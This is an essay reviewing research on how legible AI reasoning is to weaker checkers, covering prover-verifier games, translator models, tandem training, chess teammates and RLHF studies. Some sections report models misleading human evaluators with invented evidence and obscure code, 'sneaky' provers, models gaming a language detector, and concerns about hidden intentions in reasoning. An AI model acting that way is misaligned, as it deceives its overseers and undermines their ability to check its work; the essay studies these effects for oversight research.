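They also trained GPT-4o provers to help GPT-4o-mini verifiers find bugs in Python programs. The best methods improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. That comparison may overstate the provers' benefit, because a change in the training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate. The experiment can't measure a legibility tax, since the provers discussed existing programs instead of writing their own.

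### How firm is the 20-point figure?

Kirchner and colleagues give several reasons to treat their comparison with caution, including that they did not tune all the settings thoroughly. For example, they chose the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data using a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, then used the same mix for verifiers of other sizes. The failures at both ends of the range might therefore be partly due to poor settings.

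One of their human studies was also flawed. In this pilot, ten contractors had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. They may have improved with practice or become tired, and either would look like an effect of the training. The main results don't depend on this pilot, but three secondary ones do:

- Sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge in later rounds.
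- People found the solutions hard to judge when the verifier was as large as the prover.
- Training on the verifier's score alone did not make solutions significantly easier to judge.

The tax also depends on when the correctness-only training stops. Stopping it earlier would have left the prover less accurate but more legible, making the tax smaller. The researchers knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

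Some of the accuracy loss may come from how the game was set up. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same model was also being trained as the sneaky prover, to give wrong answers. The helpful prover might do better if it were a separate model from the sneaky one, or if it had a private chain of thought, which it lacked in this study.

These considerations mostly suggest that the true loss of accuracy from legibility is below 20 points for this kind of problem. The loss could be higher for other kinds. School mathematics has standard, short solutions, so the prover rarely has to give up a powerful method to be understood.

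### One model to solve and another to explain

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem however works best and training another to turn its working into a legible proof. Kim and Lee tested this in 2026. They first trained Llama-2-7b-chat as a solver, for correctness alone. Then they froze it and trained a second copy of the original model as a *translator*, which receives the problem and the solver's working and writes a proof for the verifier.

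The translator plays two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer and make the proof convincing, but if that answer is wrong, training penalises it for writing an unusually convincing proof. In the sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, learns to tell correct proofs from incorrect ones, and training continues for eight rounds.

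These are the accuracies on 1,024 new problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% | |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% | |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% | 0.1 points |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% | 34.7 points |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the problems, so it could hardly lose accuracy. Keeping the answer was easy because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The main uncertainty is whether the translations are easier to check, which Kim and Lee did not test with people. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

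One of the paper's examples suggests that a shorter proof isn't always easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so it lent 42 + 126 = 168. Before training, the faithful translator was wordy but showed this addition. After eight rounds, it calculated 42 and 126, then stated that the answer was 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator calculated the same two numbers but gave 126 as the answer. The two proofs have essentially the same steps, so readers can tell which is right only by doing the addition themselves. This is a single example, but it shows that a proof can meet the training's requirements without containing the whole argument.

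The comparison with the ordinary game is weak as well. That game captured only about 27% of the improvement from training for correctness, compared with half in the original study, so it may have trained badly. It differed from the original in its models, training algorithm and verifier's training objective, among other things. It also ended after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Kim and Lee acknowledge that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, whereas the translator started with a complete solution. A fairer comparison would let a single prover reason privately and show the verifier only the final proof, much as Kenton and colleagues did with their judge.

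Finally, the models were small and old by the standards of late 2026. The verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the solver, but it came from a newer model family, so it may not have been much weaker at mathematics. The experiment shows that splitting the work can preserve accuracy, but it doesn't show that the method would work across a thousandfold difference in compute.

Solving and proving seem to be separate skills, which supports training them separately. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) describes a small model that could find the greatest common divisor of two numbers almost every time but couldn't prove its answers to a simple checking program. After training on examples of successful proofs, it proved 60.3% of its answers, or 96.7% when the examples were annotated. The checking program was fixed and written by hand, so the model could not benefit from fooling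 a badly trained verifier.

### Does a translated proof show how the answer was found?

A translated proof can show that an answer is right without showing how the solver found it. Kim and Lee told their translator to follow the solver's reasoning, but the reward depended only on whether the two final answers matched. If the solver had used generating functions, the translator could have written an induction proof and still received the full reward. A monitor trying to learn why the solver behaved as it did would still have to read the solver's own reasoning.

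Kirchner and colleagues worried that rewarding a chain of thought for looking legible could encourage a model to hide its intentions. The split may also reduce this risk, because the solver is never trained to satisfy the verifier, but it doesn't guarantee that the solver's working is informative.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzles, rewarding it only for correct answers. They cut off its reasoning at many points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. By the end of training, the change was close to zero on 18 of the 40 tasks, so the model had essentially settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. Where the reasoning was both unimportant to the answer and unclear to a reader, a model trained to answer immediately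 did about as well. Even a perfect translation of such reasoning would not show how the model reached its answer.

People also struggle to tell which steps in a model's reasoning influenced which others. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants answered multiple-choice questions about this, and none got more than half right. A background in science or experience with AI made no difference. Du and colleagues similarly found that language models could rarely identify the steps that had changed the answer. A legible translation might make this harder if its clear order led readers to assume that the solver had worked in the same order.

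### Can clearer reasoning come free?

Yu and colleagues also tried to make reasoning clearer without losing accuracy. They removed the final answer from the model's reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the original question and once without it. If GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as *sufficient*, meaning it contained enough information to determine an answer without the question. Training on correct answers alone made the reasoning less sufficient on 17 of the 40 tasks.

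Adding a reward for sufficiency reversed this, and accuracy was about the same as with training for correctness alone. The reasoning also had more influence on the final answer. The gain persisted under a stricter test that removed restatements of the question, so it didn't come just from the model copying the question into its reasoning.

On eight tasks where the reasoning had been especially poor, the researchers first trained the model on explanations written by a stronger model, o3-mini. With enough of these explanations, the model's accuracy after later training on correct answers was about 50–63%, compared with about 30% without them. The tax was therefore negative on these tasks, though the explanations may have raised accuracy by teaching better methods as well as by making the reasoning clearer.

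These results don't contradict the loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues measured, because sufficiency is much easier to achieve than checkability. The reader in this study was a strong model, and there was no sneaky prover trying to fool it. Reasoning can also be sufficient and wrong, since a flawed argument can point clearly to one answer. The study suggests that a model can often include more of its working with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that a weak verifier could safely rely on that working.

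Among models not trained for legibility, the more accurate ones tend to produce reasoning that is slightly less helpful to weaker models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models. They gave increasingly long portions of each piece to two weaker models and measured how often those models then solved the problem. They used only problems that all 12 models had solved, so differences in the answers could not explain the results.

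Across the 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness to the weaker models was −0.39, and it barely changed when the researchers controlled for length. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate, ranked first, so a model can be both accurate and useful to weaker models. The models also differed in many ways besides accuracy, so the correlation is weaker evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and checkability than a comparison of two copies of one model would be.

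In research mathematics, AI-written proofs may be hard to follow partly because their conventions differ from those of human mathematicians. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI-written proofs tend to rebuild results from basic principles where a human mathematician would cite a known theorem. It suggests training models to cite established results more often, although nobody yet knows how well this would work. Readers could also learn to expect the AI style, which would make the proofs easier to follow without changing the model or reducing its accuracy.

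## Does output become simpler when a weaker reader must follow it?

Training a language model with a weaker partner changes how the model writes, but there is little evidence that it changes the model's ideas. In experiments on mathematics, models that gave up special notation lost at most a few percentage points of accuracy, while switching to the partner's language could reduce accuracy more. Strategy clearly changed only in chess, where the models became much weaker individual players. When no weaker reader took part in training, some models mixed languages and others repeated themselves.

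### Writing a solution together

In tandem training, the weaker model has to help write the solution, so it can't approve one it doesn't understand, as a judge can. West and colleagues paired the policy with a weaker model that stayed the same throughout, and a coin toss before each word decided which model wrote it. If the final answer was right, training made the whole solution more likely. If it was wrong, the researchers discarded the solution. The policy therefore did best when it wrote text that its partner could continue without going wrong. After training, the policy solved the test problems alone.

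Both models were versions of Llama-2-7b. The policy had already received extra training on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and solved 39% of the test problems, while its partner solved 24%. The policy had also learned from the GSM8K solutions to repeat each calculation in double angle brackets after the equals sign, as in "14 / 2 = «14/2=7»7". The partner didn't use this notation.

| Policy | Answers with brackets | Accuracy |
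|---|---|---|
| Before tandem training | 99% | 39% |
| After 20 updates with the partner | 0% | 33% |
| Later in training with the partner | 0% | about 30% |
| Trained alone by the same method | 99% | 34% |
| Trained with the partner by an improved method | 0% | about 40% |

The policy lost about nine points when it trained with its partner, but a policy that trained alone lost six, falling from 40% to 34%. The capability tax was therefore about four points, only slightly more than chance could produce on a test of 1,319 problems.

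West and colleagues blame the general fall on their simple training method. It discarded failed solutions, and because easy problems are solved more often, the policy trained mostly on those. Their improved method also learned from failures by making wrong solutions less likely, and it gave the partner's words only a fifth of the weight of the policy's own. Accuracy then stayed at about 40%, and the brackets still disappeared. There may still have been a tax, since a policy trained alone with the improved method might have risen above 40%.

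It's also unclear why the brackets disappeared. In the main experiment, training made every word of a successful solution more likely, including the half that the partner had written. The policy was partly learning to imitate its partner, so it might have dropped the brackets even if they had never caused the partner any trouble. The improved method reduced this imitation but didn't eliminate it. The brackets also aren't obviously harder to read, since they only restate a calculation without units. Their disappearance shows that the policy learned to write more like its partner, but not necessarily more simply.

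The policy also adopted its partner's language. When the researchers prompted the partner in German, French or Serbian, the policy stopped answering in English within 50 updates; with a Bulgarian partner, it took 80. Switching languages lowered accuracy more than losing the brackets did. With the French partner, accuracy settled at 22–24% under the simple method and stayed above 30% under the improved one.

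In another test, neither model had extra mathematics training and each started in a different language. The policy always wrote in English for a while, even when neither model's prompt was in English. Early solutions that mixed the two languages tended to lapse into English, Llama-2's strongest language, and those solutions succeeded more often. But the partner kept returning to its own language, and the policy eventually switched to it too.

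### Finishing what the policy started

In tandem training, the partner often has to continue for only a few words at a time. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, asked more of it. They cut off the policy's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a weaker model finish the problem. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the policy earned

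0.1·A + T

where A is 1 if the policy's own answer was right, T is 1 if the partner's answer was right, and both are otherwise 0. Helping the partner was therefore worth ten times as much as being right alone.

| Policy and test | Before training | Trained for correctness alone | Trained with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
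| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 24.8% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

Training with a partner did not lower the Qwen policy's accuracy on these tests. Its lead on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, is too small to mean much, especially as the paper elsewhere reports 76.8% for training on correctness alone. The Llama policy lost five points, but its right answers were more consistent. When each Llama policy answered every problem 64 times and submitted its most common answer, the one trained with a partner scored 63.4% and the other 59.8%.

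The partner's model family may matter more than its strength. The Qwen policy, which usually trained with a 3B Qwen partner, scored 77.6% on MATH-500 when trained with a weaker 1.5B Qwen partner and 74.0% with a 3B Llama partner. Related models probably reason in similar ways, so a policy can help a related partner without changing much.

A policy could also earn this reward by stating the answer early, which would help the partner without making the reasoning easier to follow.

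### Chess with a weaker teammate

West and colleagues adapted their method from chess, where a move expresses a strategy directly, with no notation to simplify. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) formed teams of one strong and one weak chess engine. Before every move, a coin toss decided which teammate would play, and the two could not consult. The weak engine, Maia, imitates human players at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The standard strong engine was a version of Leela rated about 3050, higher than any human player.

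The researchers built three engines to replace Leela as the strong teammate:

- *Tree* searches ahead using only Maia's own judgement of moves and positions.
- *Expector* considers who might play the next two turns and picks the move with the best average chance of winning.
- *Attuned* is Leela after further training on 10,000 team games.

Each teamed with Maia against Leela and another copy of Maia, and then played alone against Leela. The scores below count a draw as half a win, so equal opponents would each get 50%. The last column converts each score s to a rating gap of 400·log₁₀((1−s)/s) points.

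| Engine | Score with Maia, against Leela's team | Score alone, against Leela | Rating gap to Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% | about 900 |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% | about 315 |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% | about 340 |

All three won as teammates but lost badly when playing alone. Weakness itself was not an advantage, since a team of two Maias scored only 7.5% against Leela's team.

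Only Attuned's gap measures a loss from training, because Attuned began as Leela. Tree never used Leela, and Expector used a much shallower search. Even Attuned's loss came largely from imitation, because it learned from Maia's moves as well as Leela's. Hamade and colleagues also trained a version on Leela's moves alone, using 40,000 games. That version scored 36.5% against Leela, a gap of only about 95 rating points, and its team still won with 52%. Most of Attuned's lost strength therefore raised its team's score by just three percentage points. Tandem training for language models has the same weakness when it rewards the partner's words along with the policy's own.

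A strong engine can help its team win by setting traps for the other team's weak player, so a winning score doesn't show that its own weak teammate found the position easier to play. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects by changing how Expector chose moves. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its teammate scored 57.0%, so helping worked but wasn't the main reason for Expector's success.

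The engines had also adapted to Maia in particular. When the researchers replaced Maia on both teams with Stockfish, a very different engine, weakened to about Maia's level, Expector and Attuned lost, scoring 44% each. Expector did better with imitations of 23 real players, with a median score of 53.3%, even though it relied on a general model of players at each one's level. A model trained to suit one weak reader may therefore suit similar readers but not weak readers in general.

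### Did the ideas become simpler?

The chess engines changed their method in one sense, by choosing objectively worse moves that led to positions their teammate could handle or their opponents couldn't. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers measured notation, language and whether a partner could reach the right answer. None of these measurements shows whether the policy changed its method, for example by replacing a proof by generating functions with one by induction.

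GSM8K can hardly test this, because its problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and rarely offer a choice between an elementary method and an advanced one. A better test would use problems that can be solved either way and count how often the policy uses each method. The acceptance-rate formula predicts that the policy will switch to the elementary method, even if its accuracy falls sharply, when the partner spoils enough of the advanced solutions. The accuracy losses in these experiments may be small because the policy never had to give up a better method.

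### Training without a reader

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the best-known model whose reasoning became hard to read under a verifiable reward. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but did not otherwise constrain the reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing came from the underlying model, which had learned mostly from text in those two languages.

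For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. In a test on a 7B model, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the more readable text.

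R1's scores during development are harder to interpret because too much else changed between training stages to isolate the effect of readability. After training on the readable examples, R1 scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training raised the score to 79.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the finished R1 scored 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

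*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes a 3B Llama model trained on GSM8K problems in Ukrainian, with a reward for correct answers. The share of Ukrainian words in its solutions to new problems fell from 83% to 0.3%, while accuracy rose by 17 points to 71%. The model occasionally tried reasoning in English, succeeded more often when it did, and so learned to do it every time. Adding a reward for language consistency kept the reasoning in Ukrainian but lost a modest part of the accuracy gain. Whether the switch to English makes the reasoning easier or harder to follow depends on which of the two languages the overseer reads.

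Preventing such a language switch does not always reduce accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with a small model whose language consistency had collapsed to zero. A language-consistency reward restored it without reducing accuracy. But a model can exploit a crude check. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), one policy produced poor text full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the target language to pass an automatic detector. Passing the detector therefore did not show that a reader of that language could follow the reasoning.

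Reasoning can become less useful to others even if it stays in one language. When Lee and colleagues trained their Qwen policy for correctness alone, its accuracy held steady late in training, but the weaker model became clearly less successful at finishing the policy's reasoning. The correctness-only prover in Kirchner and colleagues' study also became hard to read, because it solved each problem in several ways. Some reasoning may not make sense to any reader. According to Roytburg and colleagues, Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless text.

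### How much does strong reasoning help a weaker model?

In Roytburg and colleagues' study of 12 open models, the two weaker readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a 1B Llama model. Each saw the first x% of a model's reasoning and could write up to 1,024 more tokens before answering. If μ(x) is their average accuracy at that point, then

transfer utility = average of μ(x) over x = 2, 4, 6, …, 100

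If the weaker models' accuracy rises steadily from 0% to 100% as they see more of the reasoning, the transfer utility is about 50%. If their accuracy stays at 0% until the last tenth of the reasoning and then jumps to 100%, it is about 10%. A second measure shows how evenly the help arrives, based on the point at which a weaker model first succeeds on each problem. It ranges from 0 if these points all coincide to 1 if they are spread evenly.

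The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles of a law school entrance exam. Because a model could score well by mentioning the answer early, the researchers also ranked the models after leaving out every portion that already contained the correct answer. This ranking was similar to the original, with an average correlation of 0.84. A different weaker model, with 7 billion parameters, also produced a similar ranking.

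Longer reasoning was generally more useful, with a correlation of 0.68. Accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39, with a published 95% interval of −0.42 to −0.36. That interval is far too narrow to describe what another set of models would show. The calculation apparently treats each model's results on each of the three datasets as a separate case. The 12 models' overall rankings on the two measures have a correlation of only about −0.17, which becomes about +0.27 without OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. The result is therefore better evidence about how OpenAI trained those two models than about accurate models in general. DeepSeek-R1, one of the four most accurate models, ranked third for transfer utility.

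Transfer utility seems to matter for oversight, at least in mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues had weak models judge whether reasoning was correct. Some of the reasoning contained errors the researchers had inserted, and some contained errors made by the models that wrote it. With Phi-3-Mini as the judge, a model's transfer utility correlated at about 0.9 with the share of flagged solutions that were wrong, for both kinds of error. GPT-OSS-120B's own errors were especially hard to judge. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and missed errors, Phi-3-Mini scored 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and 0.80 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's.

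On the science questions, transfer utility predicted nothing once the researchers controlled for length. Checking those answers often takes facts that a small model doesn't know, and clearer reasoning doesn't give it a way to verify them. Ordinary reward models' scores had almost no correlation with transfer utility among problems that every model had solved, so training on those scores would probably not improve transfer utility.

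### Shorter reasoning in recent models

Some recent models' reasoning is hard to follow because it leaves so much out. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with GPT-5.6 Sol and two Claude models. Developers usually hide the raw reasoning of their best models, so the study used substitute text, which might differ from the hidden reasoning. Models scored nearly as well when they wrote this substitute text as they did with their normal reasoning.

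Astra's text was the shortest and the least repetitive. It contained broadly the same kinds of step as the other models' text, such as planning and checking, but followed a more direct path and left out elementary work. In one problem, the unknowns a, b and c satisfy

a² + ab + b² = 3(a + b)
a² + ac + c² = 3(a + c)

Claude Opus 4.8 subtracted the second equation from the first, rearranged the result line by line to get (b−c)(a+b+c) = 3(b−c), noted that b and c are different, and concluded that a+b+c = 3. Astra wrote that subtracting gives (b−c)(a+b+c−3) = 0 and immediately concluded that a+b+c = 3. Astra's version is correct, but the reader has to do the algebra and notice that the last step works only if b and c differ.

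OpenAI's system card for Astra, which Luo and colleagues quote, describes a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning", so Astra writes out less of its reasoning partly because it has less need to. If a model can do several steps at once without writing them down, omitting them matters only when someone else has to read the result.

Luo and colleagues gave Astra's reasoning to other models. The stronger models used it with little loss of accuracy, but the weaker ones benefited less and sometimes failed to give the right answer even though the text contained it.

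## What happens when the limited overseers are people?

Models trained on human preferences tend to write longer, less varied text, but there is little evidence that they write more simply. In the best-known experiment with human evaluators, models learned to win approval for wrong answers, although flaws in the setup probably explain much of that result. Nobody seems to have tested whether less expert raters produce a simpler model.

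### More approval, no more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people who have only a few minutes to check an output. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs to solve competition problems. The researchers could check every output because people without a time limit had already settled the answers to the story questions and written an average of 34 tests for each programming problem.

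For the questions, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per output and could consult the story. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

Having people score outputs during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used three substitutes. One reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such stories. A second, more general one was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two replies. The third substitute rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators'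 verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

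The paper's summary gives the rise in false acceptance as 24.1% and 18.3%, which are the percentage-point increases in the first and last rows. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong outputs in both cases. Correctness barely changed, so the models mainly got better at looking right, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and slightly more time than before on the programs, so they had not become lazier.

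After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less and contained more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. Its wrong programs became harder to read rather than simpler, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own few tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The model had no incentive to write readable code, because a tangled program that passed two tests received the same reward as a clear one.

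Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Correctness improved and evaluators were misled far less often, but their approval rose only slightly or even fell. When answering questions, the model had learned to pick the right answer but not to explain it, and evaluators often chose "unsure". Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had similar trouble with mathematics solutions from a model trained only for correctness.

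### How much of the result survives criticism?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend this work and found serious problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model's input didn't include the story. When they ran the original code, the policy learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

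The policy had almost no way to raise the p in the acceptance-rate formula, which is its chance of being right, and the reward model could hardly score right answers higher than wrong ones. So better-sounding arguments were nearly the only way to earn more reward.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they gave both the reward model and the policy the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they again hid the story from the reward model and cut it short for the policy, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't improve, but the decline in the original setup also depended on the older model or the way the researchers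 prompted it.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation. The repaired policy still got 28% of the questions wrong, and people might have found those answers more convincing than before. The critics accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They object that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

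A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that common training software often cuts long inputs short, and that withholding the story imitates a person with no time to check a long text. The second point has some merit, because real overseers often can't check the sources. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model being trained, and few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about text it can't see.

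The programming result, a rise of 18.3 points, is better evidence than the larger rise of 24.1 points. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

Nobody seems to have repeated the human evaluation with a current model. The closest recent experiments use AI judges, as Kenton and colleagues did. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls Wen and colleagues' study the closest earlier result to its own subject, invented references. People can tell an answer that is well sourced from one that only looks well sourced by looking up the references, which the people who supply preference data usually don't do.

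### What do raters like?

Human feedback will make text simpler only if raters reward simplicity, and their tastes are more mixed than that. One of them is for the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and model a rater's score for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = true quality + α·log P(y | x)

where P is the probability that the model gave the answer before this training. If α is above zero, raters prefer the more predictable of two equally good answers.

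*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. The more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which model supplied the probabilities. Some of this preference could be reasonable, because predictable answers may also be clearer or better organised, even when they are no more correct.

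A small bias in the ratings can have a large effect on the model. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. Among equally good answers, the best policy then picks each one with a probability proportional to P^γ, where

γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the original model is four times as likely to tell one joke about coffee as another that is just as funny. If α is five times β, γ is 6, and the trained model is 4⁶, or 4,096, times as likely to tell the first joke as the second. The measured values of α can't be used directly in this formula, because they refer to the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. But the effect is clearly to make the likelier joke even more likely, which fits the common experience of asking a chatbot for five jokes and getting the same one five times.

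*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that the penalty itself reduces variety by making models give too much weight to majority opinions. If so, models would become more uniform even if raters did not prefer familiar responses.

Familiar text isn't necessarily simple. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of a 3B Llama model continue nearly 10,000 abstracts of medical papers. One version had only learned to predict text, and the other had the full training of a chatbot, including training on preferences. The chatbot version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other version, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4.3.

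They then tested whether people like such words. Participants, mostly from Africa, where companies often recruit raters, compared abstracts of similar length and content. They chose the version with more of the chatbot's characteristic words 52.4% of the time. The researchers excluded nearly half of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, but this small preference was statistically significant across the remaining 4,039 ratings. If training amplifies this preference, raters are pushing models towards a more scholarly vocabulary rather than a plainer one.

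Raters also tend to prefer longer answers. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained on a reward learned from users' votes on a question-and-answer site wrote longer but worse replies. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF*, found that RLHF made a 7B Llama model's answers more detailed and better structured, but also longer and more repetitive, with less variety in grammar and meaning. In one of their two tasks, other language models had imitated the human preferences, so the preferences did not come only from people. A longer answer may be easier to follow when it explains more, but repetition may make it harder to check.

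### Does the writing become simpler?

Reading-level formulas estimate how many years of schooling a text requires, usually from the length of its words and sentences. In *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024), a 13B Llama model trained on preferences wrote at an average grade level of 9.2. Adding a separate reward for readability lowered this to 7.0, with no loss of quality according to GPT-4. Training on the raters' preferences alone had evidently not made the text as simple as it could be without losing quality.

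Simplifying can also reduce accuracy. *RephQA* (2025) rewarded models for readable answers to public health questions. The best method lowered the grade level by 41.4% on average and used far fewer professional terms, but accuracy often fell, especially on factual questions and requests for advice. Developers face this trade-off only if they reward plain language.

Comparisons of grammar give mixed results. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, asked models to write the opening paragraphs of news stories and analysed every sentence with a formal grammar of English. They compared older models that had only learned to predict text with newer ones trained to follow instructions:

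- The newer models used a narrower range of words and constructions.
- A computer could parse their sentences more easily.
- Their sentences were longer, at about 22–29 tokens instead of 18–20.
- They avoided specifics such as names, dates and measurements, and used more modifiers and more phrases joined by "and".

The two groups also differed in size, training data and the prompts they received, so the study can't isolate the effect of preference training. Vague prose full of modifiers isn't what people usually mean by simple writing, though it may be easy to parse.

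Models trained to follow instructions also write in a dense style. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a study in which these models used present participial clauses, such as "killing all on board", two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 1.5 to 2 times as often. Llama models without this training wrote more like people. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a Llama model without such training matched human style best.

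### Where does the variety go?

The evidence for a loss of variety is stronger than the evidence for simplification, but it's hard to say how much raters have to do with it. After learning to predict text, a model usually imitates example answers, then trains on preferences between pairs of answers, and often ends with verifiable rewards. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed a 7B model, Olmo 3, through these stages. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the original model's variety:

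| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Verifiable rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with verifiable rewards only | | | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety by imitating examples from just two other models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model. It regained some variety from a broader set of examples, then lost much of it again in preference training. The preference data came largely from AI models, so even the 23-point drop isn't clear evidence about human taste.

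On a story-writing task, the Think model's stories became much more varied in wording, but their variety of meaning fell by more than half. An AI judge preferred them to the original model's stories more than 97% of the time. On tasks with right answers, some of the loss of variety came from fewer mistakes, and how much differed widely between tasks.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) go further in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* by counting only outputs of acceptable quality. By that measure, models trained on preferences were more varied than the others. In programming, their acceptable outputs were more alike, but they produced so many more of them that the total range was greater. Preference training may therefore give more options to someone who wants several usable ideas.

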